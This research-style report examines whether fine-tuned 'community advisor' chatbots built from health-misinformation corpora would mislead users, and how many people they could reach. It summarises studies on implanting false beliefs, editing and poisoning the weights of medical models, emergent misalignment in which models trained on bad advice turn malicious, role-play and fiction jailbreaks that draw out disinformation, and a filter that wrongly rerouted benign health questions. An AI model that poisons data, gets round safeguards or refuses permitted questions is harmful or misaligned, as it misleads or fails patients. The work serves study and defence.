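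Even warnings in the training text may not stop a model from repeating false claims. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false still treated it as true. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the warning many times or attributed the claim to a debunked conspiracy website. Stating the correct fact alongside the false claim worked better, but the models still expressed the false claim 39.9% of the time on average. A model trained on a forum archive could therefore repeat its rumours as fact, even if sceptical members had replied "this is a myth" to every one.

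### Training a model to accept its prompt

A builder can fine-tune a model to believe its prompt, so the line between prompting and fine-tuning isn't sharp. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with a tagged statement of the claim before each document. They then put a claim the model had never seen in the tag and asked simple questions about it. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't cite the tag as its source. The original model passed 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%.

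When the original model agreed with a tagged claim, it nearly always mentioned where the claim came from. The Kennedy campaign's chatbot also revealed the source of its claims. This kind of training makes such mentions much less common, so a user would find it harder to tell whether a claim came from an instruction or from something the model had learned.

The beliefs were weaker than those from documents about a single claim, and the model abandoned them more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. The researchers also added a stage of training that rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. They searched the model's internal activity for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", and found few when it answered from a tagged claim. This is reassuring about the measurement,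 but the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the models were fairly small.

Sutradhar and Roger also found a side effect of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. A health advisor with the same problem might treat a newly invented supplement or syndrome as real.

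### Corrupted medical knowledge

Medical researchers have mostly studied sabotage, in which an attacker secretly corrupts a model that doctors or patients trust. In *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) changed one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The layer works somewhat like a lookup table that links a subject to what the model associates with it. They calculated the change that would replace one association with another, rather than training the model on documents. For example, they could make the model associate insulin with treating low blood sugar instead of high.

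Researchers tested this kind of change on 1,038 biomedical facts. Before the change, the model assigned a higher probability to the false ending of a sentence than to the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7% of cases, and in 95.0% when the researchers reworded the sentence. Its ability to predict ordinary text did not change, so a general language test would not have detected the sabotage. A language model wrote the test items, but a doctor who checked 50 of them found only one that clearly failed to match the intended falsehood.

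The published version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), repeats the experiment with the newer Llama-3 8B and false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered model and the original gave different answers 36.0% of the time. This figure measures changed answers rather than errors, since the original may have been wrong on some of those questions.

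These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that similar direct edits produced shallow and incoherent beliefs. The results probably differ because the teams attempted different things. Han and colleagues replaced one association at a time and mainly checked whether the model completed sentences accordingly. Slocum's team used a different editing method to try to teach the model a whole story with causes and consequences, then argued with the edited model. Changing what a model writes after "Insulin treats" is much easier than making it reason like someone who holds a different theory of diabetes.

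An attacker may not need access to the weights. In 2025 Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had planted false medical information in a widely used training dataset. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published on the US health-care research agency's AHRQ PSNet, summarises the experiment, and the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the main figures. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data raised harmful responses to the test prompts by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The team also built a filter that checked the model's statements against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and about a fifth of its alarms were false.

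The tiny percentage is alarming for companies that train on the open web, but it has little bearing on a community advisor, whose builder chooses the whole corpus and is open about its slant. The finding about benchmarks is more useful for understanding these advisors. A community advisor could score as well as its base model on a general test, and its model card could report this truthfully, even though its answers about measles had completely changed.

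Even without sabotage, the web pages that base models learn from contain many false medical claims. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, examined 12 disputed claims in three large public training datasets. For each claim, they sampled documents in which the two key terms appeared close together and had GPT-4o judge whether each document supported or opposed the claim. In Dolma, one of the datasets, 31% of the documents that took a side on vaccines and autism supported a link, which they estimate comes to about 46,000 documents. The figure was 61% for fluoride causing cancer, 66% for magnets relieving arthritis and 4% for microchips in vaccines. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

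The models' answers followed this balance to some extent. None of the three models whose training data the team could inspect denied the claims about fluoride or magnets. The share of supporting documents also predicted false answers better than their raw number did, which suggests that rebuttals have some effect. This is only a correlation, based on 12 claims and a handful of small models.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether there was evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it, compared with 31% when they asked how the supposed effect worked. Models with extra medical training were no safer on direct questions, where 17% of answers supported the claim, and did about as badly on questions that assumed the effect was real, where 27% did.

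The builder of a community advisor may not have to teach the model much new material, because the base model's training data already includes arguments for magnet therapy and against fluoride. Fine-tuning only has to make the model favor those arguments. This fits the finding that fine-tuning instills claims more easily when the model already rates them as fairly plausible.

### What changes with a community's own text

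The experiment by Chu and colleagues comes closest to a real community corpus. They gathered 2.6 million tweets about dieting, weight loss and body image, and identified six communities from patterns of retweeting, ranging from one that promotes eating disorders to one that opposes them. For each community they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 tweets, together with 52,000 general-purpose examples so that it could still follow instructions. An expert compared tweets written by the fine-tuned model with tweets written by an unaltered model that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. In 248 of 300 cases, the expert thought the fine-tuned model sounded more like the community.

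The team then gave the fine-tuned models a standard screening questionnaire for eating disorders, asking each question 50 times. On concern about body image, the model of the community promoting eating disorders scored 45.0, the keto-diet model 33.3 and the model of the opposing community 13.3. Training on short posts about everyday life was enough to pass on an attitude, even though the posts weren't written to teach the model any particular claim. The experiment didn't test the models' advice, and a model whose answers express worry about weight might still give a user sensible information about food.

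A community's writing is also much less consistent than a synthetic corpus, because forum members disagree, change their minds, joke and wander off the subject. Since agreement between documents helped implanted claims stick, a raw forum archive should produce weaker beliefs than 40,000 documents written to support one claim. Excluding dissent from the corpus would reduce this difference. Such a corpus could also be far bigger than a synthetic one. If the CWC model's corpus really holds about 40 billion words, it is some 2,000 times the size of the one Slocum and colleagues used for each claim.

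Real corpora also mix true and false statements. An archive from people with ME/CFS may contain accurate observations about pacing their activity alongside a mistaken theory of the cause, and training rewards the model for learning both. The experiments on implanted claims also provide little evidence about training on a one-sided selection of genuine research, in which every document may be accurate.

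Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts, whereas a community's outlook ties facts to values and to one another. A corpus might teach that chemotherapy is poison, that oncologists profit from it and that diet cures tumours. Each claim helps to explain away objections to the others, which could make the whole set harder to argue with than any one false fact. The set could also be easier to argue with, since claims that conflict with basic biology at several points give the base model's earlier training more chances to affect the model's answers.

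## How the answers differ from those of ordinary chatbots

Ordinary chatbots also give wrong health advice, so a community advisor leaves its users worse off only where its answers are worse than those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The gap is probably wide on vaccines, but it may be narrow on nutrition and stem-cell treatments because mainstream chatbots also give poor answers on those topics.

### What ordinary chatbots get wrong

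In a *BMJ Open* audit, Tiller and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Experts in each field rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, with 30% "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic". BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, describes a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

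That figure is a poor guide to the answers people normally get. The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. They also ran the test in February 2025, on models that the companies have since replaced. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They rarely sounded unsure, and they refused only two questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. In Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, the medical researcher Mahmud Omar says that doctors, unlike chatbots, hedge or order another test when they are unsure.

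Rates of problematic answers were lower in a study by Draelos and colleagues that used gentler questions, taken from patients' own requests for medical advice. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, which summarises the study, these rates ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%.

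Mainstream chatbots are very reliable on well-known vaccine myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 myths from a list kept by Germany's public health institute. The researchers asked about each myth twice, once as a curious sceptic and once as a believer who claimed that experts agreed and wanted the evidence compiled. Two medical raters judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but the raters did not know which model had written which answer, and anyone can download the ratings. A harder test would use less familiar claims and a user who argues back.

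Newer models still make mistakes, and how often depends heavily on the model and the test. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports on NOHARM, a study of 100 clinical cases led by researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-5.5 did best, but 8.9% of its responses had potential for severe harm. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, did worst, at 24.5%. A narrower study of one wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer contained potentially harmful advice.

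The NOHARM figures matter for community advisors because a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's ordinary errors. Mistral NeMo, the base of the CWC model, is older and far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, so it probably gave a good deal of bad medical advice before anyone fine-tuned it to change its outlook.

Ordinary chatbots are still weak on stem-cell treatments. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (November 2026) described an experiment in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A parent looking into stem-cell treatment for an autistic child may therefore find a clinic's sales claims without using a community advisor.

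Mainstream products can also hold back too much. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter passed requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions during the four days of the initial release. The filter rerouted 48.6% of them, including 32 of the 36 about cancer, and another 21 answers stopped partway through. The researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answers, so many of the rerouted questions could still have received a good one. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 19% of the same questions. The Fable filter rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?", and someone who asks that and gets a safety notice could easily come to prefer an advisor that always answers.

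### Turning a mainstream model into a source of disinformation

An operator can make a mainstream model as one-sided as a fine-tuned one, at least for a single answer. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts telling five models to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice, including whether vaccines are safe and whether garlic is better than antibiotics for an infection (all ten are listed in The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*).

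Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, meaning false content meant to mislead. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok Beta and Llama 3.2-90B Vision each produced it in all 20 of their answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20. Some answers cited invented references. Llama, the only open-weight model of the five, produced disinformation as often as three of the four closed models.

The team also looked through OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT. According to RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*, chatbots there gave health disinformation 97% of the time. That figure presumably covers only the suspicious chatbots that the researchers picked out.

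Much the same group later tested newer models with requests from an ordinary user instead of instructions from an operator. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), they repeated a test from 2023, entering 90 prompts into each of six platforms in late November 2025. Thirty of the prompts were direct requests for disinformation on subjects such as vaccines and autism. Another 30 disguised the request by giving the chatbot a character to play, and the other 30 by asking for fiction.

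| Platform and model | Direct request | Playing a character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

ChatGPT produced no disinformation, while Copilot produced it in two thirds of cases, although both ran recent OpenAI models. The versions differed slightly, but Microsoft's own instructions and filters probably account for much of the gap. Copilot had refused every direct request in 2023, so a platform's safeguards can get worse over time. The results in the fiction column are more relevant to producing propaganda than to giving advice, because a person who asks for a story knows it is fiction.

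*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) found that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. A closed model, a version of GPT-4o on Copilot, refused only 15 of 50 requests over four rounds of attempts.

None of these studies used a prompt like those a community would write for itself, such as an instruction to answer as a naturopath who supports informed choice. Because such an instruction does not require false answers, a model is less likely to refuse it than the researchers' instructions, though its answers may also include more of the mainstream view.

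### What open weights add

A system prompt is enough to give a site's visitors one-sided answers by default. Fine-tuning also builds the slant into the model file, so anyone who copies the file gets it, and makes the model less likely to drop the slant on plausible claims when a user argues. This is a modest advantage for a community that only wants a chatbot on its website. The bigger change with open weights is that no AI company is involved in the conversations after the model is released.

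A company that hosts a model can add protections outside the weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's filter, or replace a model that answers badly. ChatGPT wrote disinformation on direct request in 2023 but refused all such requests in the 2025 test. Copilot's decline shows that a company's changes don't always help. An operator who rents a model may get some of the improvements without doing anything, or may find that the naturopath prompt no longer works.

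A downloaded advisor has only the protections in its weights and any its operator adds. Corrections don't reach copies already on people's devices, so even an advisor trained on entirely sound data will go out of date as medical advice changes.

Running a model on one's own phone also leaves no record with anyone else. This helps people who don't want a technology company to hold their questions, such as someone with HIV or a history of mental illness, but it makes mistakes much harder to detect. A company that receives a complaint about a dangerous dose can search its records for similar answers, warn the people affected and correct the model. With a downloaded advisor, the first sign of trouble might be a doctor noticing that several patients had taken the same strange remedy. Visitors to an advisor's website can't count on either privacy or the correction of mistakes, since the site's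 operator can read their questions and has no obvious reason to look for medical errors.

### Side effects of training on bad medical advice

Fine-tuning can also affect answers on subjects that the corpus never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

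In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then trained models on bad advice instead of bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the responses, counting them as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

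Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. For example, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. The result for subtle errors is still more relevant here, because a natural-health article is more likely to misread a trial than to tell readers never to see a doctor.

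A corpus can have this effect even if only part of it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct health answers with subtly wrong ones, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong, while for code it appeared once three quarters of the examples were wrong.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns that researchers can examine individually. The pattern with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the damaged copies behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give harmful advice, so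 strengthening that character makes the model better at predicting the bad examples. The character's other habits then appear in the model's other answers. The pattern was already more active when only 5% of the health answers were wrong, before the test questions revealed any problem.

The effect is easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore a model corrupted by training on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well on the test questions, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. The builder of a health advisor could perhaps train it on correct advice about another subject to remove the general malice while keeping most of the slant on health.

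Small open-weight models show the effect too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, on harmful medical advice. They reported in October 2026 that 360 of its 1,344 answers to questions outside medicine (26.8%) were misaligned. Training on risky financial advice gave 34.5%. A copy trained on harmless medical advice produced no misaligned answers in a pilot of 112, but the pilot used different questions. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the questions and the grading differed.

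Some examples of bad advice do more damage than others when a model is trained on them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example contributed to misaligned answers, then removed some examples and retrained the model. They used OpenAI's datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education, not its health dataset. An open model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference, while removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40% and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%.

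The influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and different models were sensitive to different examples. Paulo and colleagues compared examples within one dataset, whereas OpenAI compared whole datasets, so this result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding about subtle errors. Neither result gives a builder a simple rule for spotting the worst material.

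Correcting bad training examples may work better than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had little measurable effect, while replacing the same examples with correct answers cut the rate of misalignment by about a third. If this holds for other corpora, a forum that corrects its most dangerous posts before training will benefit more than one that removes them.

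### Whether sincere writing has the same effect

All of these datasets contain advice from models that were asked to give wrong answers. Most of what communities that dispute medical consensus write is sincere, and much of it is correct. Training on their writing may strengthen a different persona, perhaps a kindly healer who distrusts drug companies. Such a model could still tell a cancer patient to refuse chemotherapy, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to recommend unrelated crimes such as bank robbery.

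Betley's original experiments give some support to this idea. Paulo and colleagues recount that models did not become broadly misaligned when the insecure code in the training examples was presented as teaching material. The code was just as unsafe, so the apparent motive must have affected what the models learned.

OpenAI's tests on human writing support the same conclusion. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report training GPT-4o on faulty material that people had produced naturally, including wrong solutions to maths problems and vulnerable code from public projects. Some of the models gave strange and occasionally nasty answers, but so did models trained on good human writing. Once the team excluded incoherent models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic-persona pattern was not very active either. This is the best available evidence on honest mistakes, although none of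 the datasets consisted of health advice. The team does not rule out that other human writing could cause misalignment.

How the corpus is built could matter more than whether its authors are sincere. Some builders use a language model to turn community posts into questions and answers. This produces fluent, confident replies to a user who has asked for help, much like those in OpenAI's subtly wrong health dataset. A subtly wrong answer about a drug dose doesn't show whether its author was malicious or mistaken, so a model that has learned standard medicine might treat the two alike. If so, a corpus of forum posts in the members' own words, with their hesitations and personal histories, would be safer than a polished set of answers based on the same posts.

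One standard test question is, in cruder terms, whether chemotherapy is a trick by drug companies to sell treatments for hair loss. A model trained on anti-chemotherapy texts might well agree, and a grader could count that answer as misaligned even though the model would only be repeating what its builder meant to teach. Researchers measuring the effect in a real advisor would need to report answers to such questions separately from answers about money, crime or power, where a bad answer would be a true side effect.

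### Emergencies and advice to see a doctor

The most worrying side effect would be that an advisor stops sending people to hospital in an emergency. Published experiments come close to testing this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* includes questions about a child who may have swallowed a button battery, a girl who has drunk bleach and a user who has felt pressure in the chest for half an hour. They belong to a group on safety and harm, which drew misaligned answers more often than the questions about opinions or everyday relationships. The models had been trained on bad advice about cars, careers and education, so the misalignment had spread well beyond those subjects. But the group also includes questions about email fraud and scuba diving, and the paper gives no separate rate for emergencies.

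No one appears to have run such a test on a model trained on a community's sincere texts. Training on texts that repeatedly describe hospitals as dangerous could make a model less likely to recommend going to one. But articles about refusing vaccines rarely mention swallowed batteries, so the model might still answer questions about them as the base model would. Training on an archive from people with a long illness might improve the advice, since experienced patients often know which symptoms need urgent care.

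How often an advisor recommends a doctor should also be compared with how often its base model does. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often 27 mainstream models told users with mental-health questions to consult a professional. The share was 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 79.4% for Claude Fable 5, 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.7% for Grok 4.3. A community advisor that did so 65% of the time would be within the normal range, but if its base model had done so 95% of the time, the fine-tuning would have lowered the rate substantially. Answers to the emergency questions should be compared with the base model's in the same way.

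## How many people such advisors could reach

Two thirds of American adults have heard the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, but far fewer believe it. About one in eight American adults visits a low-credibility health website in a typical month. Hearing a false claim, visiting a site that makes it and believing it are different things, though discussions of health misinformation often conflate them, and none is the same as using a chatbot built on the claim. People can hear a rumour from a relative or from a news report that debunks it. They may visit a site to scoff at it, and those who believe the claim may never ask a chatbot about the subject.

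No one appears to have published user numbers for any community advisor, so an estimate has to start from what researchers know about the other groups.

### Visits to low-credibility health sites

Most studies of exposure to health misinformation rely on self-reports. In *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) instead linked the survey answers of 1,059 American adults to records of their web browsing and YouTube viewing. Over about four weeks, the participants opened some 9 million URLs, including 500,000 YouTube videos. The researchers identified the health sites and rated their credibility.

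According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, 13% of participants visited at least one low-credibility health site, and these visits made up 3% of all health browsing. If the sample is representative of the country, 13% is about 35 million adults. The most active tenth of participants accounted for more than three quarters of the visits, mostly because so many participants made none. If the 13% had all made the same number of visits, the top tenth of participants would still have accounted for 77% of them (10 ÷ 13).

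Henry reports in *Older people are more likely to be exposed to online health misinformation* that exposure to low-credibility health content rose with age and was concentrated among people over 60. Older adults have more reason to look up health information, but low-credibility sites also made up a larger share of their health browsing. They watched less YouTube than younger people, but a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources. People who read low-credibility political news were also more likely to come across low-credibility health content.

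The researchers were surprised to find little traffic from Google, Facebook or partisan news sites. People clicked through from other low-credibility sites or went directly. Those who believed false health claims were more likely to visit, but four weeks of browsing data can't show whether the belief or the visits came first. An advisor that Natural News promotes to its readers would probably draw the same kind of traffic.

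*Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2025) seems to describe the same fieldwork in more detail. The participants belonged to a panel run by the polling company YouGov and had volunteered to let it track their devices. The browsing records date from October to December 2023. People who distrust institutions may be less willing to accept tracking, so the true share of visitors could be higher than 13%.

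In that paper, 593 participants also judged whether cancer headlines were accurate. Each ten-percentile drop in performance was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the chance of visiting a low-credibility site. The worst-performing quarter ranked themselves, on average, at the 60th percentile. People like this would have trouble noticing an advisor's mistakes.

### Hearing a claim and believing it

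In May 2026 KFF asked 2,480 American adults about four false claims.

| False claim | Had heard it | Definitely true | Probably true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 66% | 4% | 22% | 33% |
| Covid-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46% | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA | 36% | 4% | 20% | 31% |
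| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29% | 3% | 14% | 44% |

KFF asked everyone whether they had heard the claim and, right after that, whether they thought it was true. Some of the "probably true" answers must therefore come from people who first heard the claim in the interview.

Belief in a claim doesn't always rise as more people hear it. Between March 2024 and May 2026, the share who had heard that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles went from 18% to 29%, while the share who thought it true went from 19% to 17%. But between June 2023 and May 2026, the share who had heard the claim about Covid-19 deaths rose by 5 percentage points, and the share who believed it rose by 7.

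KFF also sorted people by their answers to all four questions. Eight per cent leaned towards believing every claim, 55% leaned towards rejecting every one, and 31% gave mixed answers and were unsure about at least half. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 45% were in the mixed group. A vaccine-sceptical advisor could therefore have considerable influence over hesitant parents who have not made up their minds.

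### Weekly chatbot users and vaccine myths

KFF found early in 2026 that 32% of adults had used AI for health questions in the past year. In the May poll, 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and 20% did so at least weekly. The question gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so the answers mainly reflect use of mainstream products.

The weekly users were more likely to believe some of the myths. Thirty-five per cent thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of people who never used AI for health. The link remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. KFF asked all the questions at one time, so the poll can't show whether chatbots are spreading the myth. There are at least two other explanations for the link.

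Worry about vaccines may lead people to use a chatbot. A parent who half believes the claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism has more questions than one who has never doubted the vaccine, and may not want to ask a paediatrician. Something else may also lead people both to believe the claim and to use a chatbot, such as lacking a trusted provider. According to KFF's *Poll* (2026), 39% of adults without a trusted doctor or other provider believed the claim, compared with 24% of those who had one. People without a trusted provider also have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot. KFF doesn't list having a trusted provider among the factors it controlled for when it compared AI users with non-users.

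Reis and colleagues put common vaccine myths to three mainstream chatbots, and every answer refuted the myth. This also counts against the simplest causal explanation for the gap. Chatbots could still reinforce a belief when answering leading questions or responding to less familiar claims, but selection probably explains much of the gap.

National trends can't show whether weekly use of AI for health raises belief in the MMR claim. Weekly use rose from 13% to 20% of adults between June 2024 and May 2026, while belief stayed at about a quarter of adults. But even if weekly use caused the whole 15-point gap, this increase in use would have raised belief nationally by only about 1 percentage point (0.07 × 15), too little to detect in a poll with a 3-point margin of error.

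### Reach and persuasion

A small audience limits the total effect of even very persuasive material. The clearest evidence comes from a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen and colleagues. To estimate how much vaccine-related links on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine, they multiplied each link's persuasive effect by its reach.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how a team estimated the effect of vaccine links on Facebook users' intentions to get vaccinated. The team ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. The team used these results, crowd ratings and language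 software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with Facebook's view counts.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. CIDRAP's *Study* gives enough detail for a rough check of what this meant for Facebook's 233 million American users. False claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points in the experiments, so:

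(8.7 million views ÷ 233 million users) × 1.5 points ≈ 0.06 points per user

"Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook" estimates that links flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Vaccine-sceptical links that nobody had flagged lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

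These are estimates of intentions, and they assume that a headline has the same effect in a survey as in a Facebook feed. But the gap in reach is so wide that moderate errors in the persuasion figures would not reverse the result.

The same arithmetic applies to a community advisor. Suppose one has 10,000 users and talking to it affects each of them 20 times as much as reading a flagged headline. Its total effect would equal that of 200,000 headline views, about 2% of the flagged views in the study. A mainstream chatbot that was slightly wrong on the same subject could easily do more harm overall, because a fifth of American adults consult such chatbots about health every week. These are averages across a population, though, and a cancer patient who relies on the community advisor could still be in danger.

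### What a download count measures

The only public usage figures for most community advisors are download counts, such as the 734 downloads in a month that Hugging Face showed for the CWC model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says that the site counts requests for certain files, including HEAD requests, which software uses to get information about a file without downloading it. The CWC model comes in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads all the compressed versions of a model adds several downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures are "not deduplicated by user".

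Automated requests can inflate the download total further. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, attribute this to bots, software tests and repeated fetching, and say it is worst for small models. They also note that downloads undercount users when an organisation serves many people from one copy.

| What happens | Downloads counted | People who might use the model |
|---|---|---|
| A script fetches the file every night for 30 days | 30 | Perhaps none |
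| One person copies a page with eight GGUF versions | 8 | 1 |
| An operator downloads one file and opens a public website with 5,000 visitors | 1 | 5,000 |
| A customer buys a phone with the model already installed | 0 | 1 |
| A user passes the file to a friend on a memory stick | 0 | 1 |

Copies uploaded by other people have separate download counts. In *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF*, etemiz offers the Consumer Wellness Center's model under a different name and calls it much better than its predecessor. That page showed 116 downloads in a month. Its title includes both "CWC" and "Enoch", which makes it more likely that the two names refer to the same model. Downloads from Adams's own site would not be included in either total.

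Researchers can remove some of the noise in download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, partly because some had hardly any users besides their developers. Lambert and Brand found that cruder counts agree well with other evidence of use, but they studied about 1,500 leading models. One badly configured script could account for most of the downloads of a model that gets a few hundred a month.

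Even if each of the 734 downloads was by a different person, which is a generous assumption, a year at that rate would reach fewer than 9,000 people. The size of BrightU.AI's audience is unknown, but it could be much larger because the site is free and needs no technical skill.

### The probable audience

A crude estimate of the ready-made market in the United States is about 7 million people. If 13% of adults visit low-credibility health sites in a month, 20% ask a chatbot about health every week, and the two habits are independent, then 2.6% of adults do both. The habits are not fully independent. Visitors to such sites tend to be over 60, whereas KFF found the heaviest use of AI for health among adults under 50, which would make the overlap smaller. Weekly AI users' greater belief in vaccine myths would make it larger. Most of these people have probably never heard of Enoch or Alter AI,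 and those who have may be content with ChatGPT. If 1% of the 7 million adopted a community advisor, it would have 70,000 users.

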